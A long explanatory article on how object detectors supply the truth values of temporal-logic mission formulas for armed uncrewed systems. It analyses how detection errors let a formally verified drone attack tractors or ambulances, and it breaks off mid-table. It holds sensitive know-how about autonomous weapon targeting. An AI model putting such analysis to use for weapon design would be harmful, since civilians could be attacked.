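# Learned perception predicates in formal mission specifications for uncrewed weapon systems

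## What is a formal mission specification, and where does the detector come in?

An uncrewed weapon system is an armed aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody aboard. If its operators won't steer it minute by minute, someone has to define beforehand what counts as carrying out the task correctly. One way is to write a formal mission specification, a formula in a mathematical logic that some sequences of events satisfy and others violate. Engineers can use software to check a plan against the formula or to build a controller from it.

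Formal mission specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of statements about sequences over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Roboticists later adopted it, and *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites multiple surveys in which LTL is the predominant logic for robot requirements.

A mission formula for an armed drone may well contain the word "vehicle". The logic treats this word only as a symbol that is true at some moments and false at others. In many recent robots, an object detector determines when the symbol is true. The detector is a neural network trained on example images, which makes "vehicle" a learned predicate. The people who approve a mission can read the formula, but it is much less clear how much they can learn from it about what the drone may attack.

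Formalising a mission exposes and settles some ambiguities. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) distinguish a mission requirement, which is in ordinary language, from a mission specification, which has a precise semantics. Their example requirement, "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", leaves the order unclear. An expert who wants the kitchen first might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), where F means "eventually", but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. The fix is to add that the robot stays out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. Formalising the mission does not require anyone to define a kitchen, and no definition is needed in a building with a floor plan.

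### One mission in symbols

Suppose an armed drone is to circle over an area until a vehicle appears. It may attack only while there is a vehicle in view, and never while there is an ambulance in view. In LTL:

(loiter W vehicle) ∧ G(engage → vehicle) ∧ G(ambulance → ¬engage)

The four words are atomic propositions, the basic symbols of the formula. "Loiter" and "engage" describe what the drone is doing, while "vehicle" and "ambulance" describe what is in front of its camera. The signs ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then".

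LTL treats time as a series of steps. A trace is an infinite sequence that gives the set of propositions true at each step. G φ ("always") holds if φ is true at every step. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. The loitering clause uses W ("weak until"), which does not require ψ to ever become true, so φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. This lets the drone complete its mission by loitering all day if no vehicle appears. With U, a day of empty roads would count as a failed mission, and no controller could guarantee success because no controller can make a vehicle appear.

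| Trace | Satisfies the formula? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {loiter} at every step | Yes | No vehicle appears, so loitering for ever is enough |
| {loiter}, {loiter}, {vehicle, engage}, then nothing | Yes | A vehicle is present when the drone engages |
| {loiter}, {vehicle}, then nothing | Yes | The drone leaves without attacking |
| {loiter}, {loiter}, {engage}, then nothing | No | The drone engages with no vehicle present |
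| {loiter}, {vehicle, ambulance, engage}, then nothing | No | The drone engages with an ambulance present |

So the formula permits an attack but never requires one. Its propositions are also independent of each other. The formula doesn't encode the fact that an ambulance is a vehicle, and renaming the two propositions p and q would not change its logic. The logic also has no objects. "Vehicle" is true when there is a vehicle anywhere in view, and "engage" is true when the drone is attacking anything. If a truck and a shed are in the same frame, attacking the shed satisfies the formula as well as attacking the truck does. Some other part of the system has to ensure that any attack is aimed at the vehicle.

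### Where the labels come from

*Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, 2014) constructs traces in the standard way. It models the drones as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. A run of the system is a sequence of states, and its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels.

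In their scenario, operators plan routes for several surveillance drones over a road network with restricted zones. Every atomic proposition is a position, such as "drone 1 is at waypoint 3", so the labelling function only has to compare coordinates. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still uses this style of specification. It translates spoken-style orders into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL in which the atoms are inequalities over quantities such as position and velocity. A no-fly zone becomes a few inequalities on the drone's coordinates. A position fix can be off by some metres, but the meaning of the proposition is clear from the map.

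"Vehicle" is different, because no inequality on the drone's own position and speed settles whether the thing on the road below is one.

### From formula to controller

To act on a formula, software first converts it into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The running mission needs two working states. In the waiting state, the drone must loiter and may not engage while "vehicle" is false. The first step at which "vehicle" is true moves the automaton into a released state. From that step on, the drone never has to loiter, even if the road is empty a second later, and it may engage whenever "vehicle" is true and "ambulance" is false. Any other behaviour ends in failure.

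*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) showed how to generate such a controller automatically for missions that depend on what a robot senses. One of its examples is structured much like the drone's mission. A robot searches four regions of a twelve-region workspace for a character named Nemo. If it finds him, it stays put and turns its camera on; if he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search. The proposition sNemo becomes true when the sensor detects Nemo.

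Their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment moves first by setting the sensor propositions, and the robot then replies with a move. If the robot can win against every environment behavior that the stated assumptions allow, the algorithm extracts an automaton that plays the winning replies. At run time, the robot repeatedly reads its sensors, converts the readings to true or false, looks up the next state of the automaton, and drives or acts accordingly.

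A detector performs the step that turns the readings into true or false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues modelled all sensors as binary and called this a reasonable abstraction even for vision systems. They also assumed that the sensors always give the correct state of the world, and left relaxing that assumption to future research.

### How an image becomes "vehicle = true"

A detector takes an image and returns a list of detections, not a truth value. In the notation of *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), each detection consists of a rectangular box defined by two corner points, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a label that names a class.

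Converting this list into a proposition requires a rule and a score threshold. A simple rule is that "vehicle" is true for an image if the list contains at least one detection labeled "vehicle" with a score at or above the threshold. Designers can choose other rules, such as requiring the detection to persist over several frames.

Suppose that for one frame the detector returns a box labeled "vehicle" with a score of 0.71, and a box around the same object labeled "ambulance" with a score of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, "vehicle" is true and "ambulance" is false. The controller receives only these two truth values, so the ambulance score is lost, as is any difference between 0.71 and 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes "ambulance" true for the same frame and network, and the formula then forbids the attack, even though the threshold does not appear in the formula.

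The formula does not supply the class names either. A closed-set detector can report only the classes its developers fixed at training. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) recounts that early detectors were all closed-set and had to be retrained to add a class. An open-vocabulary detector receives its class names as text when it runs, and searches the image for whatever those words describe. The words for one class are that class's prompt, and the full list of names the detector receives at once is its vocabulary. An operator could replace "vehicle" with "military truck" between flights without changing the network.

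*VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026) distinguishes open-vocabulary detection from "open-ended" detection, in which a model generates the candidate categories during the run and no person supplies a list. The automaton receives the same kind of true or false value in either case, so the controller has no information about where the class names came from.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

A false positive occurs when the detector reports a class that is not there, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that is. Developers usually count both box by box, by comparing the detector's output with boxes people have drawn on test images. The comparison uses intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) defines a true positive as a reported box for which this ratio reaches a chosen level, such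 as 0.5. A reported box that matches no drawn box is a false positive, and so is a second box on an object that already has one. A real object that no reported box matches is a false negative.

Two ratios condense these counts, in the form that *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives them:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

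Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes how lowering the score threshold reduces precision and increases recall.

A mission formula contains no boxes, however, so box counts apply to it only roughly. If the detector in the truck and shed example puts a "vehicle" box on the shed and misses the truck, its developers will record one false positive and one false negative, yet "vehicle" is correctly true because the truck is in view. A redundant second box lowers precision but leaves "vehicle" true. Neither precision nor recall includes true negatives, the frames of empty road on which the detector correctly reports nothing, and these may make up most of a loitering flight.

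Precision and recall for a class also do not show what the detector mistakes it for. A confusion matrix does, with a row for each true class, a column for each class the detector reports, and the frequency of each combination in the cells. For the running mission, one important cell is in the ambulance row and the vehicle column. If the detector labels an ambulance "vehicle" and does not also report "ambulance", the controller is allowed to attack it.

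It therefore helps to distinguish the world trace, which is the sequence of propositions that are actually true over time, from the detector trace, which is the sequence the detector reports. When the drone attacks the mislabelled ambulance, the world trace contains the step {vehicle, ambulance, engage}, which violates the formula, but the detector trace contains {vehicle, engage}, which satisfies it.

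### Where ordinary words become propositions

So far, "vehicle" has been a symbol that an engineer writes into a formula and connects to a detector. In recent research, the words often come directly from a user's sentence. None of the systems below carries a weapon, but they show where a phrase enters the logic and what then gives it a truth value.

An early example is a drone that people command in ordinary English, described in *Grounding Language to Landmarks in Arbitrary Outdoor Environments* (Berg, Bayazit and colleagues, 2020). Previous systems needed a language model trained on the landmarks of one particular map. This system kept the speaker's own words as atoms in the formula, so "Go to the big blue bear but avoid the main green" became F(big blue bear ∧ ¬main green). The only predicates defined in advance were logical operators such as "and" and "not". A separate component then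 matched each phrase to an entry in OpenStreetMap, a public map database, by comparing word embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when words have similar meanings. In the paper's illustration, "medicine store" resolves to CVS, a pharmacy chain, with a medical research lab as the next candidate. The matching used no camera, though the paper mentions that a model could use images or robot sensor data for the same purpose.

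The bear formula has a flaw similar to the one in the kitchen example. Under the standard meaning of F, it holds as soon as the drone is at the bear and not at the green, even if the drone crossed the green to get there. The formula ¬main green U big blue bear uses "until" (U) to require the drone to stay off the green along the way. Anyone who reads LTL can find this mistake by reading the formula, but no one can tell that way whether "medicine store" will lead to the pharmacy or to the research lab.

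*Lang2LTL-2* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) added images of landmarks. The robot has a landmark database in which each proposition stands for one landmark and comes with a function that gives its truth value in any state, in effect a labelling function split up by proposition. If a landmark has only a photograph, the system captions it by prompting a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about an image, with "What is the most obvious object in this image?" The system then uses text embeddings to match the user's phrase to the captions, and geometric rules to pick out, say, the red car to the right of the bakery. The matching relies on stored images and does not check that the car is still there.

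LIMP, presented in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), also works without a landmark database. A large language model translates an instruction into LTL. Each atom combines a robot skill (near, pick or release) with a description of an object, which can be as elaborate as "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". The open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT and the segmentation model SAM then search images the robot has already taken of the space. The system places every match on a 3D map and discards those that fail spatial tests such as "is above" or "is next to".

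LIMP also includes a human check of the formula. Before the robot acts, the system shows the user the object descriptions it extracted and the order of the subgoals in plain English, and the user can correct them. Quartey and colleagues name misclassification by the detector as the main source of error in finding the objects. They offer a 3D view in which users can inspect where the system has located things, but put interactive correction of misclassifications outside the scope of their work. The robot can therefore go to the wrong object even after the user has confirmed the specification.

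Those systems search for objects using maps or images from an earlier visit. *ViTL* (Liang, Dai and Vasile, 2026) instead runs a detector, YOLOv7-E6E, while the robot explores a home it has never seen (in simulation, for the experiments). A language model translates "Clean either the chair or the couch, then turn on the tv" into F((chair ∨ couch) ∧ F tv), with cleaning and switching on reduced to reaching the object, and standard software turns the formula into an automaton. The detector reports the objects in view, while a VLM only scores which direction looks most promising for the search. If the detector reports a couch while the robot is still looking for a chair, the planner switches to the couch, since either will do. The automaton advances when the robot reaches its target, and the robot relies on the detector's label as evidence that the target is a couch.

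With an armed drone in place of the household robot, the people who approve the mission have a target class in mind, the category of objects they mean the drone to attack. They may, for example, take "vehicle" to mean military trucks. The drone acts on the extension of the predicate, the set of things for which "vehicle" comes out true in practice. That set depends on the network's training, the class list or prompt, and the threshold, so two drones with the same formula but different detectors can attack different things. Law and policy use the term "target profile" for the stored conditions under which a weapon treats what it senses as a target.

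## What does a proof about the mission establish when a detector supplies the facts?

Suppose software has proved that the drone controller's responses satisfy the mission formula for every sequence of detector reports. This proof is about the detector trace, because the controller's only information about the road is the truth values of "vehicle" and "ambulance" that the detector sends. Whether the world trace also satisfies the formula depends on how accurately the detector reports what is on the road, which the proof does not cover.

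Researchers usually state the assumption of perfect perception openly. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that correctness guarantees for controllers rely heavily on it. If the perception software reports only the most likely class, the controller treats that class as the truth. *PlatoLTL* (2026), on reinforcement learning for agents that follow LTL instructions, assumes a labelling function that is always right, and remarks that most work in its field does the same. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states the assumption as a condition: there is a set R of safe states, a perfect observer h\* and a controller g\* such that, from any state x in R, the next state f(x, g\*(h\*(x))) is also in R. A system that starts in R and uses g\* therefore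 stays safe forever, provided that its observer really is h\*.

### One flight, two traces

Suppose the people who approved the mission use "vehicle" to mean military trucks. A farmer drives a tractor onto the road, the detector labels it "vehicle" with a score above the threshold, and the drone attacks.

| Step | On the road | World trace | Detector trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | {loiter} | {loiter} |
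| 2 | Tractor | {loiter} | {loiter, vehicle} |
| 3 | Tractor | {engage} | {vehicle, engage} |

The detector trace satisfies every clause of the formula. The world trace violates G(engage → vehicle) at step 3, because there is no truck in view. The controller has not malfunctioned, and the proof is still correct. An investigator who later checked the recorded truth values against the formula would find no violation, and would have to look at the images to find the error.

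In ordinary English, though, a tractor is a vehicle. Someone who reads the formula that way would write "vehicle" into the world trace at steps 2 and 3 and conclude that the mission went as specified. The formula is well defined under both readings, so there is no definite world trace until someone fixes the target class outside the formula. For the running mission, "vehicle" will be true in the world exactly when a military truck is in view.

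### Which errors break the guarantee

The guarantee can still hold in the world when the detector is imperfect, because often only one kind of error matters for a given proposition, and the formula shows which kind.

To see this, first rewrite the formula so that negation signs stand only directly in front of atomic propositions. Logicians call this negation normal form, and *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) notes that every LTL formula has an equivalent of this kind that is longer only by a constant factor. An arrow hides a negation, since "if a then b" means "not a, or b". The running mission becomes:

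(loiter W vehicle) ∧ G(¬engage ∨ vehicle) ∧ G(¬ambulance ∨ ¬engage)

"Vehicle" occurs only positively, with no ¬ in front of it, and "ambulance" occurs only negatively.

Every LTL operator except negation is monotonic, so making more of its parts true never makes the whole false. Moreau (2024), in *Positive and monotone fragments of FO and LTL*, expresses this with an ordering on traces. One trace is lower than another of the same length if every proposition true at a step of the lower trace is also true at that step of the higher one. A formula without negations that holds on the lower trace also holds on the higher one. For example, if φ U ψ holds, then ψ is true at some step and φ at every step before it, and making more propositions true cannot change either fact. Moreau works with finite traces, but the same argument, made one operator at a time, also applies to infinite ones.

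If we treat "no ambulance" and "not engaging" as propositions in their own right, the formula has no negations left. If the detector also never reports a vehicle that is not there and never misses an ambulance, then "vehicle" and "no ambulance" are true in the world trace at every step where they are true in the detector trace. The same holds for propositions about the drone's own actions, because those actions are the same in both traces. By monotonicity, the world trace then satisfies the formula whenever the detector trace does.

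The same reasoning covers any mission formula. A detector with no false positives is enough for a proposition that occurs only positively, and a detector with no false negatives is enough for one that occurs only negatively. If a proposition occurs both ways, this argument needs a detector that makes neither error.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) relies on a similar one-sidedness in a setting without object classes. It verifies, in a compressed version of the state space, that a system reaches a goal region and avoids unsafe ones. Compression distorts the regions, so the method computes guaranteed under- and over-approximations of each. Verification can then safely use a goal region that is slightly too small and unsafe regions that are slightly too large. The method can compute these bounds because the original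 regions are exactly defined, whereas an object class such as "vehicle" has no exact region.

### What this means for each clause

The attack clause, G(engage → vehicle), is violated when the drone attacks while the detector falsely reports a vehicle, and how often that happens is a question of probability. A false positive while the drone is holding fire does not violate the clause, though it may release the drone from loitering too early. If the detector misses a truck, the drone loses an opportunity but does not violate the clause, because the formula never required an attack.

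The prohibition, G(ambulance → ¬engage), fails when the detector misses an ambulance. A false report of an ambulance only makes the drone hold fire. The clause's protection therefore depends on the detector's recall on ambulances, not on its precision or its average score over all classes. If recall is 0.95, the clause does nothing for one ambulance in twenty. Adding G(tractor → ¬engage) after the accident with the farmer would have the same limitation, since it would protect only tractors that the detector recognises as tractors.

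The two errors can also occur together. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) models an unreliable labelling function in which the probability of each proposition depends only on its own sensor output. On the drone, however, one network supplies both propositions from one image. If it labels an ambulance "vehicle" and nothing else, that one mistake is a false positive for the attack clause and a false negative for the prohibition, so neither clause can compensate for the other's error.

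Both missed detections and false detections can violate some missions' specifications. In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car must stop before a stretch of sidewalk if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop there otherwise. The proposition "pedestrian" occurs negatively in the first requirement and positively in the second. Badithela and colleagues remark that designers of safety-critical systems typically optimise for recall, and show that this is not always the best way to satisfy the formal requirements. The drone's mission would also become vulnerable to both errors if its operators added G(vehicle → F report), an order to report every vehicle, because a missed truck would then violate the specification too.

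### Why perception resists specification

To prove that a detector makes no false positives on "vehicle", engineers would need a second definition of "vehicle" to compare it with. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a stop sign to show why this is difficult. A formula over pixels would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. If engineers could write such a formula, they argue, they could turn it directly into a detection program and would not need machine learning. Military trucks would be harder to define than stop signs, which follow a standard design, because trucks come in many models and a drone may see one from above, under a net or half hidden by trees.

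In one sense, a formula for "vehicle" over pixels exists, because a trained network can be written as one. Xie and colleagues give each neuron a variable and constrain it to equal the neuron's activation function applied to the weighted sum of its inputs. Together, these constraints reproduce the network's output for any image, including its mistakes, so checking a detector against its own formula would never reveal an error.

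Verification tools can prove some properties of a network without a definition of the class. The best known is robustness to small changes, which means that every image within a distance ε of a given image x\* gets the same label as x\*. This property can hold even when the label is wrong. For example, a network that labels the tractor a "vehicle" is robust in this sense if it gives the same label to every image within ε of the original.

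A developer can still specify an error rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider this relatively straightforward for object detection. For a network N, they define the error as

Σ 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} · O(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, the indicator 1{…} is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. The function f gives the true label of every input, and for "vehicle" nobody has f in written form. Developers have a finite set of images that people have labelled, which is the point of the slogan Bensalem and colleagues quote, "data is the new specification". If different people would label the same image differently, some error remains even for the best possible classifier. A burnt-out truck, or an army truck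 carrying wounded soldiers, could easily divide the labellers in this way. More data would not decide whether the people who approved the mission meant to include it.

### A second network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues propose a way around the missing definition. They train another neural network g to recognise stop signs and use it in the specification of the driving network f:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

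They call g a specification network. Their verifier translates both networks and the rule into arithmetic constraints, and a solver searches for an image that breaks the rule. If no such image exists, the rule holds for every possible image.

Xie and colleagues tested this on small networks for handwritten digits and for ten classes of German traffic sign, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One rule required f to output a class whenever g detected it. The verifier proved the rule for all the traffic-sign networks, which they attributed to the low resolution. It found counterexamples for the digit networks, except in one case where it timed out. The experiments show that such rules can be checked, but the networks were far smaller than a modern detector.

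The proof establishes that f responds correctly whenever g outputs "yes", but g's training still determines what "yes" means. In the rule, "g detects a stop sign" occurs negatively, like "ambulance" in the drone's prohibition, so a stop sign that g misses places no requirement on f. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. This helps, but two datasets can have the same gap. If neither contains a tractor with a covered trailer, both networks may classify one as a truck, and the verifier will find that they agree.

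A solver that searches every possible image for counterexamples often returns meaningless noise. Xie and colleagues therefore add an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data, and apply the rule only to images that it reconstructs well. The counterexamples then look much more like real digits, but the specification now includes another learned predicate, "realistic image".

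The most promising part of the proposal may be Xie and colleagues' suggestion that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks as references. An authority could publish one "ambulance" network and require every manufacturer's detector to match it. All manufacturers would then have the same standard, and outsiders could examine it. "Ambulance" in the specification would also legally mean whatever that network accepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that if the network supplying a concept has learned it wrongly, the verified property changes meaning too.

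### When the formula trains the detector

Marconato and colleagues mainly study reasoning shortcuts, a fault that can arise when a logical rule helps to train the perception network. Because drawing and labelling boxes is expensive, some researchers train a network on the outcome of a rule and let it learn the intermediate concepts. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network gets the outcomes right using the wrong concepts.

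In the driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain dashcam images and the correct action, stop or go. A network that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights always chooses the correct action, because both mean "stop". More data of this kind would not correct the mistake, even if the data were free of errors and included every combination of lights and pedestrians. If someone reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during an emergency even when there are pedestrians on the road.

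If the rule maps two different combinations of concepts to the same outcome, the outcome alone does not determine which combination was in the image. Marconato and colleagues state that, even with infinite data, when the map from concepts to outcomes is not one-to-one, at least one incorrect concept detector achieves the same best possible training score as the correct one.

The drone's formula has this property. Suppose developers trained "vehicle" and "ambulance" only on whether an attack would be permissible in each image, that is, on whether there was a truck and no ambulance. The following reports would fit the training data perfectly:

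| On the road | Attack permissible? | Correct report | Shortcut report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Neither | Neither |
| Truck only | Yes | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Ambulance only | No | Ambulance | Neither |
| Truck and ambulance | No | Vehicle, ambulance | Neither |

This network never reports an ambulance. Instead, it reports "vehicle" only when it detects a truck with no ambulance nearby, which enforces the prohibition in the original mission. Operators then add missile launchers to the permitted targets, using a separate and accurate launcher detector, and leave the clause G(ambulance → ¬engage) unchanged. When an ambulance is parked beside a launcher, "launcher" is true and "ambulance" is false, so the new formula permits the controller to attack, although anyone reading it would think that it protects the ambulance.

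*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on sequences of images, where the labels show only whether each whole sequence complies with a temporal formula, not what any single image shows. The paper's example is a factory rule against packaging a product before inspection is complete. If the network misreads images and a forbidden sequence looks compliant as a result, the verdict conflicts with the label, and training corrects the network. A misreading that leaves the verdict unchanged produces no such correction.

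In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) call a shortcut "unremovable" if it comes from the formula alone and survives when the data include every possible observation. They give an algorithm that finds all such shortcuts for a temporal formula. In one of their game-like tasks, an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. Nothing in the task distinguishes the pickaxe from the gem, so the network may swap their labels. Marconato and colleagues report that commonly used formulas have extremely many such shortcuts, but that the shortcuts do not harm learning on a single task. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules.

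*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can also satisfy a rule trivially. If training aimed only to make the drone's formula true, a "vehicle" detector that never reports anything would fully achieve that aim, because the drone would then loiter forever, which satisfies the formula.

The direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, as developers of ordinary object detectors already do when they train on hand-drawn boxes. Such a detector can still be wrong about tractors, but it did not learn that error from the mission formula. Shortcuts become a concern if developers cut back on labelling or later fine-tune the perception network on mission outcomes. Where labels are too expensive, Marconato and colleagues propose bears, a method that trains five to ten concept detectors to fit the same outcomes in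 different ways. If the detectors disagree about a concept, the data have not determined its meaning. The method does not correct the concept, but it shows developers which ones to label.

### What the proof rules out with any detector

The proof is still useful because it shows that the drone will not keep firing after the detector has stopped reporting a truck, or ignore an ambulance first reported after the attack has begun. This holds for every possible sequence of reports, even if the detector is poor, whereas a test campaign can try only some of the infinitely many sequences. The exception is a proof that relies on assumptions about how the reports behave, for instance that an ambulance does not vanish from one frame to the next. A flickering detector could break such an assumption, and then the guarantee would no longer hold even for the detector trace.

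Proven clauses that contain no learned predicates also hold in the world when the detector is wrong. If the mission includes G(engage → inside_area), and "inside_area" comes from the drone's position, then mistaking a tractor for a truck cannot lead to an attack outside the area, though an error in the position fix could. Such a clause limits where the detector's mistakes can do harm, but it does not protect a farmer inside the area.

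Requiring events in a fixed order can also make some detector errors harmless. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model as the labelling function for an automaton that tracks a robot's progress. If the automaton requires the robot to unlock a drawer before opening it, a false report that the drawer is open cannot advance the task before the unlocking step. Other wrong labels can still move the automaton into the wrong state, so the system keeps a probability for each possible state instead of committing to one. The running mission has no intermediate step like unlocking the drawer, so a single false "vehicle" label is enough to release the drone.

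A conditional proof is perhaps most useful for narrowing down what remains to be checked. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system and the learned component separately, then connecting the requirements at the two levels. For the drone, the analysis of the formula shows that the detector's testers should concentrate on false reports of trucks and on missed ambulances. To count either error, they first need test images in which someone has decided which vehicles are military trucks and which are ambulances.

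## How do detection errors affect whether the mission is carried out as written?

If testers collect such images and count the detector's mistakes, the resulting confusion matrix gives error rates per image. But the people who approved the mission need to know how likely a failure is over the whole flight. The same error rate per image can make a flight nearly safe or almost certain to fail, depending on the formula, how often the detector runs, whether its mistakes repeat, and what is on the road.

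### From the confusion matrix to the mission

Badithela and colleagues published a method for this calculation in 2021. Its inputs are a confusion matrix, a controller and an LTL formula, and its output is the probability that the system satisfies the formula. Write C(y, x) for the share of test images of class x that the detector labels y. The method has four steps:

1. Fix what is really there, x.
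2. For every state s of the system and every label y that the detector might report, look up the state to which the controller moves.
3. Add up the probabilities of all labels that lead to the same move. The chance of going from s to s′ is Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), where the sum runs over the labels y that make the controller go from s to s′.
4. Treat the states and these probabilities as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker, such as the programs Storm and PRISM, then computes how likely a run of the chain is to satisfy the formula.

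Every state of the chain includes the true class x, and the formula refers to x rather than the reported label. The result is therefore the probability that the world trace satisfies the formula.

Their example is the car that must stop for a pedestrian on the sidewalk and must not stop otherwise. The road has 65 cells, and the car has to stop in cell 56, just before the sidewalk. It can change its speed by only one unit per step. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the car follows a braking plan that ends in cell 56. If it reports some other object, the car slows to a speed of 1, and if it reports nothing, the car speeds up to its limit. The detector looks again at every step, with these probabilities:

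| Detector reports | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

In one example, a car starts at speed 10 with a pedestrian on the sidewalk and needs ten steps to stop in the right cell. In each of the first nine steps, the car brakes correctly if the detector reports either "pedestrian" or "other object", which happens with probability 12/15. At the tenth step, the detector must report "pedestrian", which it does with probability 10/15. Although the detector recognises the pedestrian two times in three, the car stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The paper prints 0.895, which is a misplaced decimal point.)

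The calculation also shows that some cells of the matrix matter more than others. Mistaking the pedestrian for another object is harmless until the last step, but at this speed the car cannot recover from even one report of an empty sidewalk. A slower car has time to recover, and in the experiments the chance of stopping for the pedestrian generally fell as the starting speed or the speed limit rose.

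Badithela and colleagues then varied the detector's precision and recall on pedestrians. By their formulas, a detector with recall 0.95 and precision 0.7 misses the pedestrian in 5% of looks and falsely reports one in about 20% of looks at another object or an empty sidewalk. With the two values swapped, it misses the pedestrian in 30% of looks and the false reports fall to about 2%. High recall made the car more likely to stop when it should, but also more likely to stop when no pedestrian was there. The specification forbids both failures, so maximising either recall or precision alone cannot satisfy all of it. Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work start from the formal requirements and derive the confusion matrices that would best satisfy them.

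The paper calls its analysis preliminary, and the analysis rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the scene never changes and that the detector always knows where the object is and errs only about its class. One matrix of average error rates applies at every distance, so the detector is as accurate from fifty cells away as from the next cell. Each look is also an independent draw from that matrix, which may be the least realistic assumption because a camera sees nearly the same picture many times a second.

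### An hour over an empty road

The running mission yields a very small Markov chain. While the road is empty, each look leaves the drone in the waiting state unless the detector wrongly reports a vehicle, which releases it for good. (The error rates in this example and the two that follow are illustrative, not measurements of any detector.)

If the detector looks once a second for an hour, and each look has an independent 0.1% chance of a false trigger, the chance of no false triggers in all 3,600 looks is 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 97%, and the first is more likely than not to come within twelve minutes.

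A detector that is right about 99.9% of empty frames will almost certainly end the loitering with no truck in view. The formula permits an attack at the same step, so a drone ordered to engage as soon as it detects a vehicle will fire at whatever the detector has marked as one. Keeping the chance of a false trigger below 1% for the hour would require an error rate under three per million frames.

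Missed trucks matter much less to this formula. "Until" needs only one true report, so a truck that stays in view gives the detector many chances. If the detector recognises a truck in only half of its looks, independently each time, the chance that it misses the truck in all of thirty looks is about one in a billion. The operators could therefore raise the score threshold for "vehicle" a long way and add only a few seconds' delay. This is a stronger argument against maximising recall than the car example. High recall does matter for "ambulance", because there a miss is the dangerous error.

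Each time a system queries its detector it risks an error, and a designer can control how often it does so. In *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023) trained an agent that carries forward its uncertainty about past events and learns when to query its event detector. In one grid-world test, where each needless query had a 10% chance of ending the task in failure, this agent scored better than one that queried at every step. A loitering drone has less scope to reduce its queries, because it needs its detector to find a truck.

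### Mistakes that last

One way to reduce false triggers is to count "vehicle" as true only after three detections in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive looks all produce false detections is 0.001³, or one in a billion. An hour contains 3,598 such triples, so the chance of a false trigger in that hour falls from 97% to less than four in a million.

But a detector that mistakes a tractor with a covered trailer for a truck in one frame will probably do the same in the next, because the tractor still looks the same. Suppose the drone passes over 20 objects that resemble trucks, and the detector has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a truck the whole time it is in view. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Requiring three or even thirty detections in a row does not change this figure, because the detector repeats the mistake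 in every frame.

A confusion matrix cannot distinguish these situations. An entry of 2% may mean that the detector mislabels every tractor in a random 2% of looks, or that it mislabels 2% of tractors in every look. If each of the 20 objects is in view for 60 looks, the chance of a false trigger is:

| How the 2% arises | One detection is enough | Three in a row required |
|---|---|---|
| Every object, in a random 2% of looks | Almost 100% | About 0.9% |
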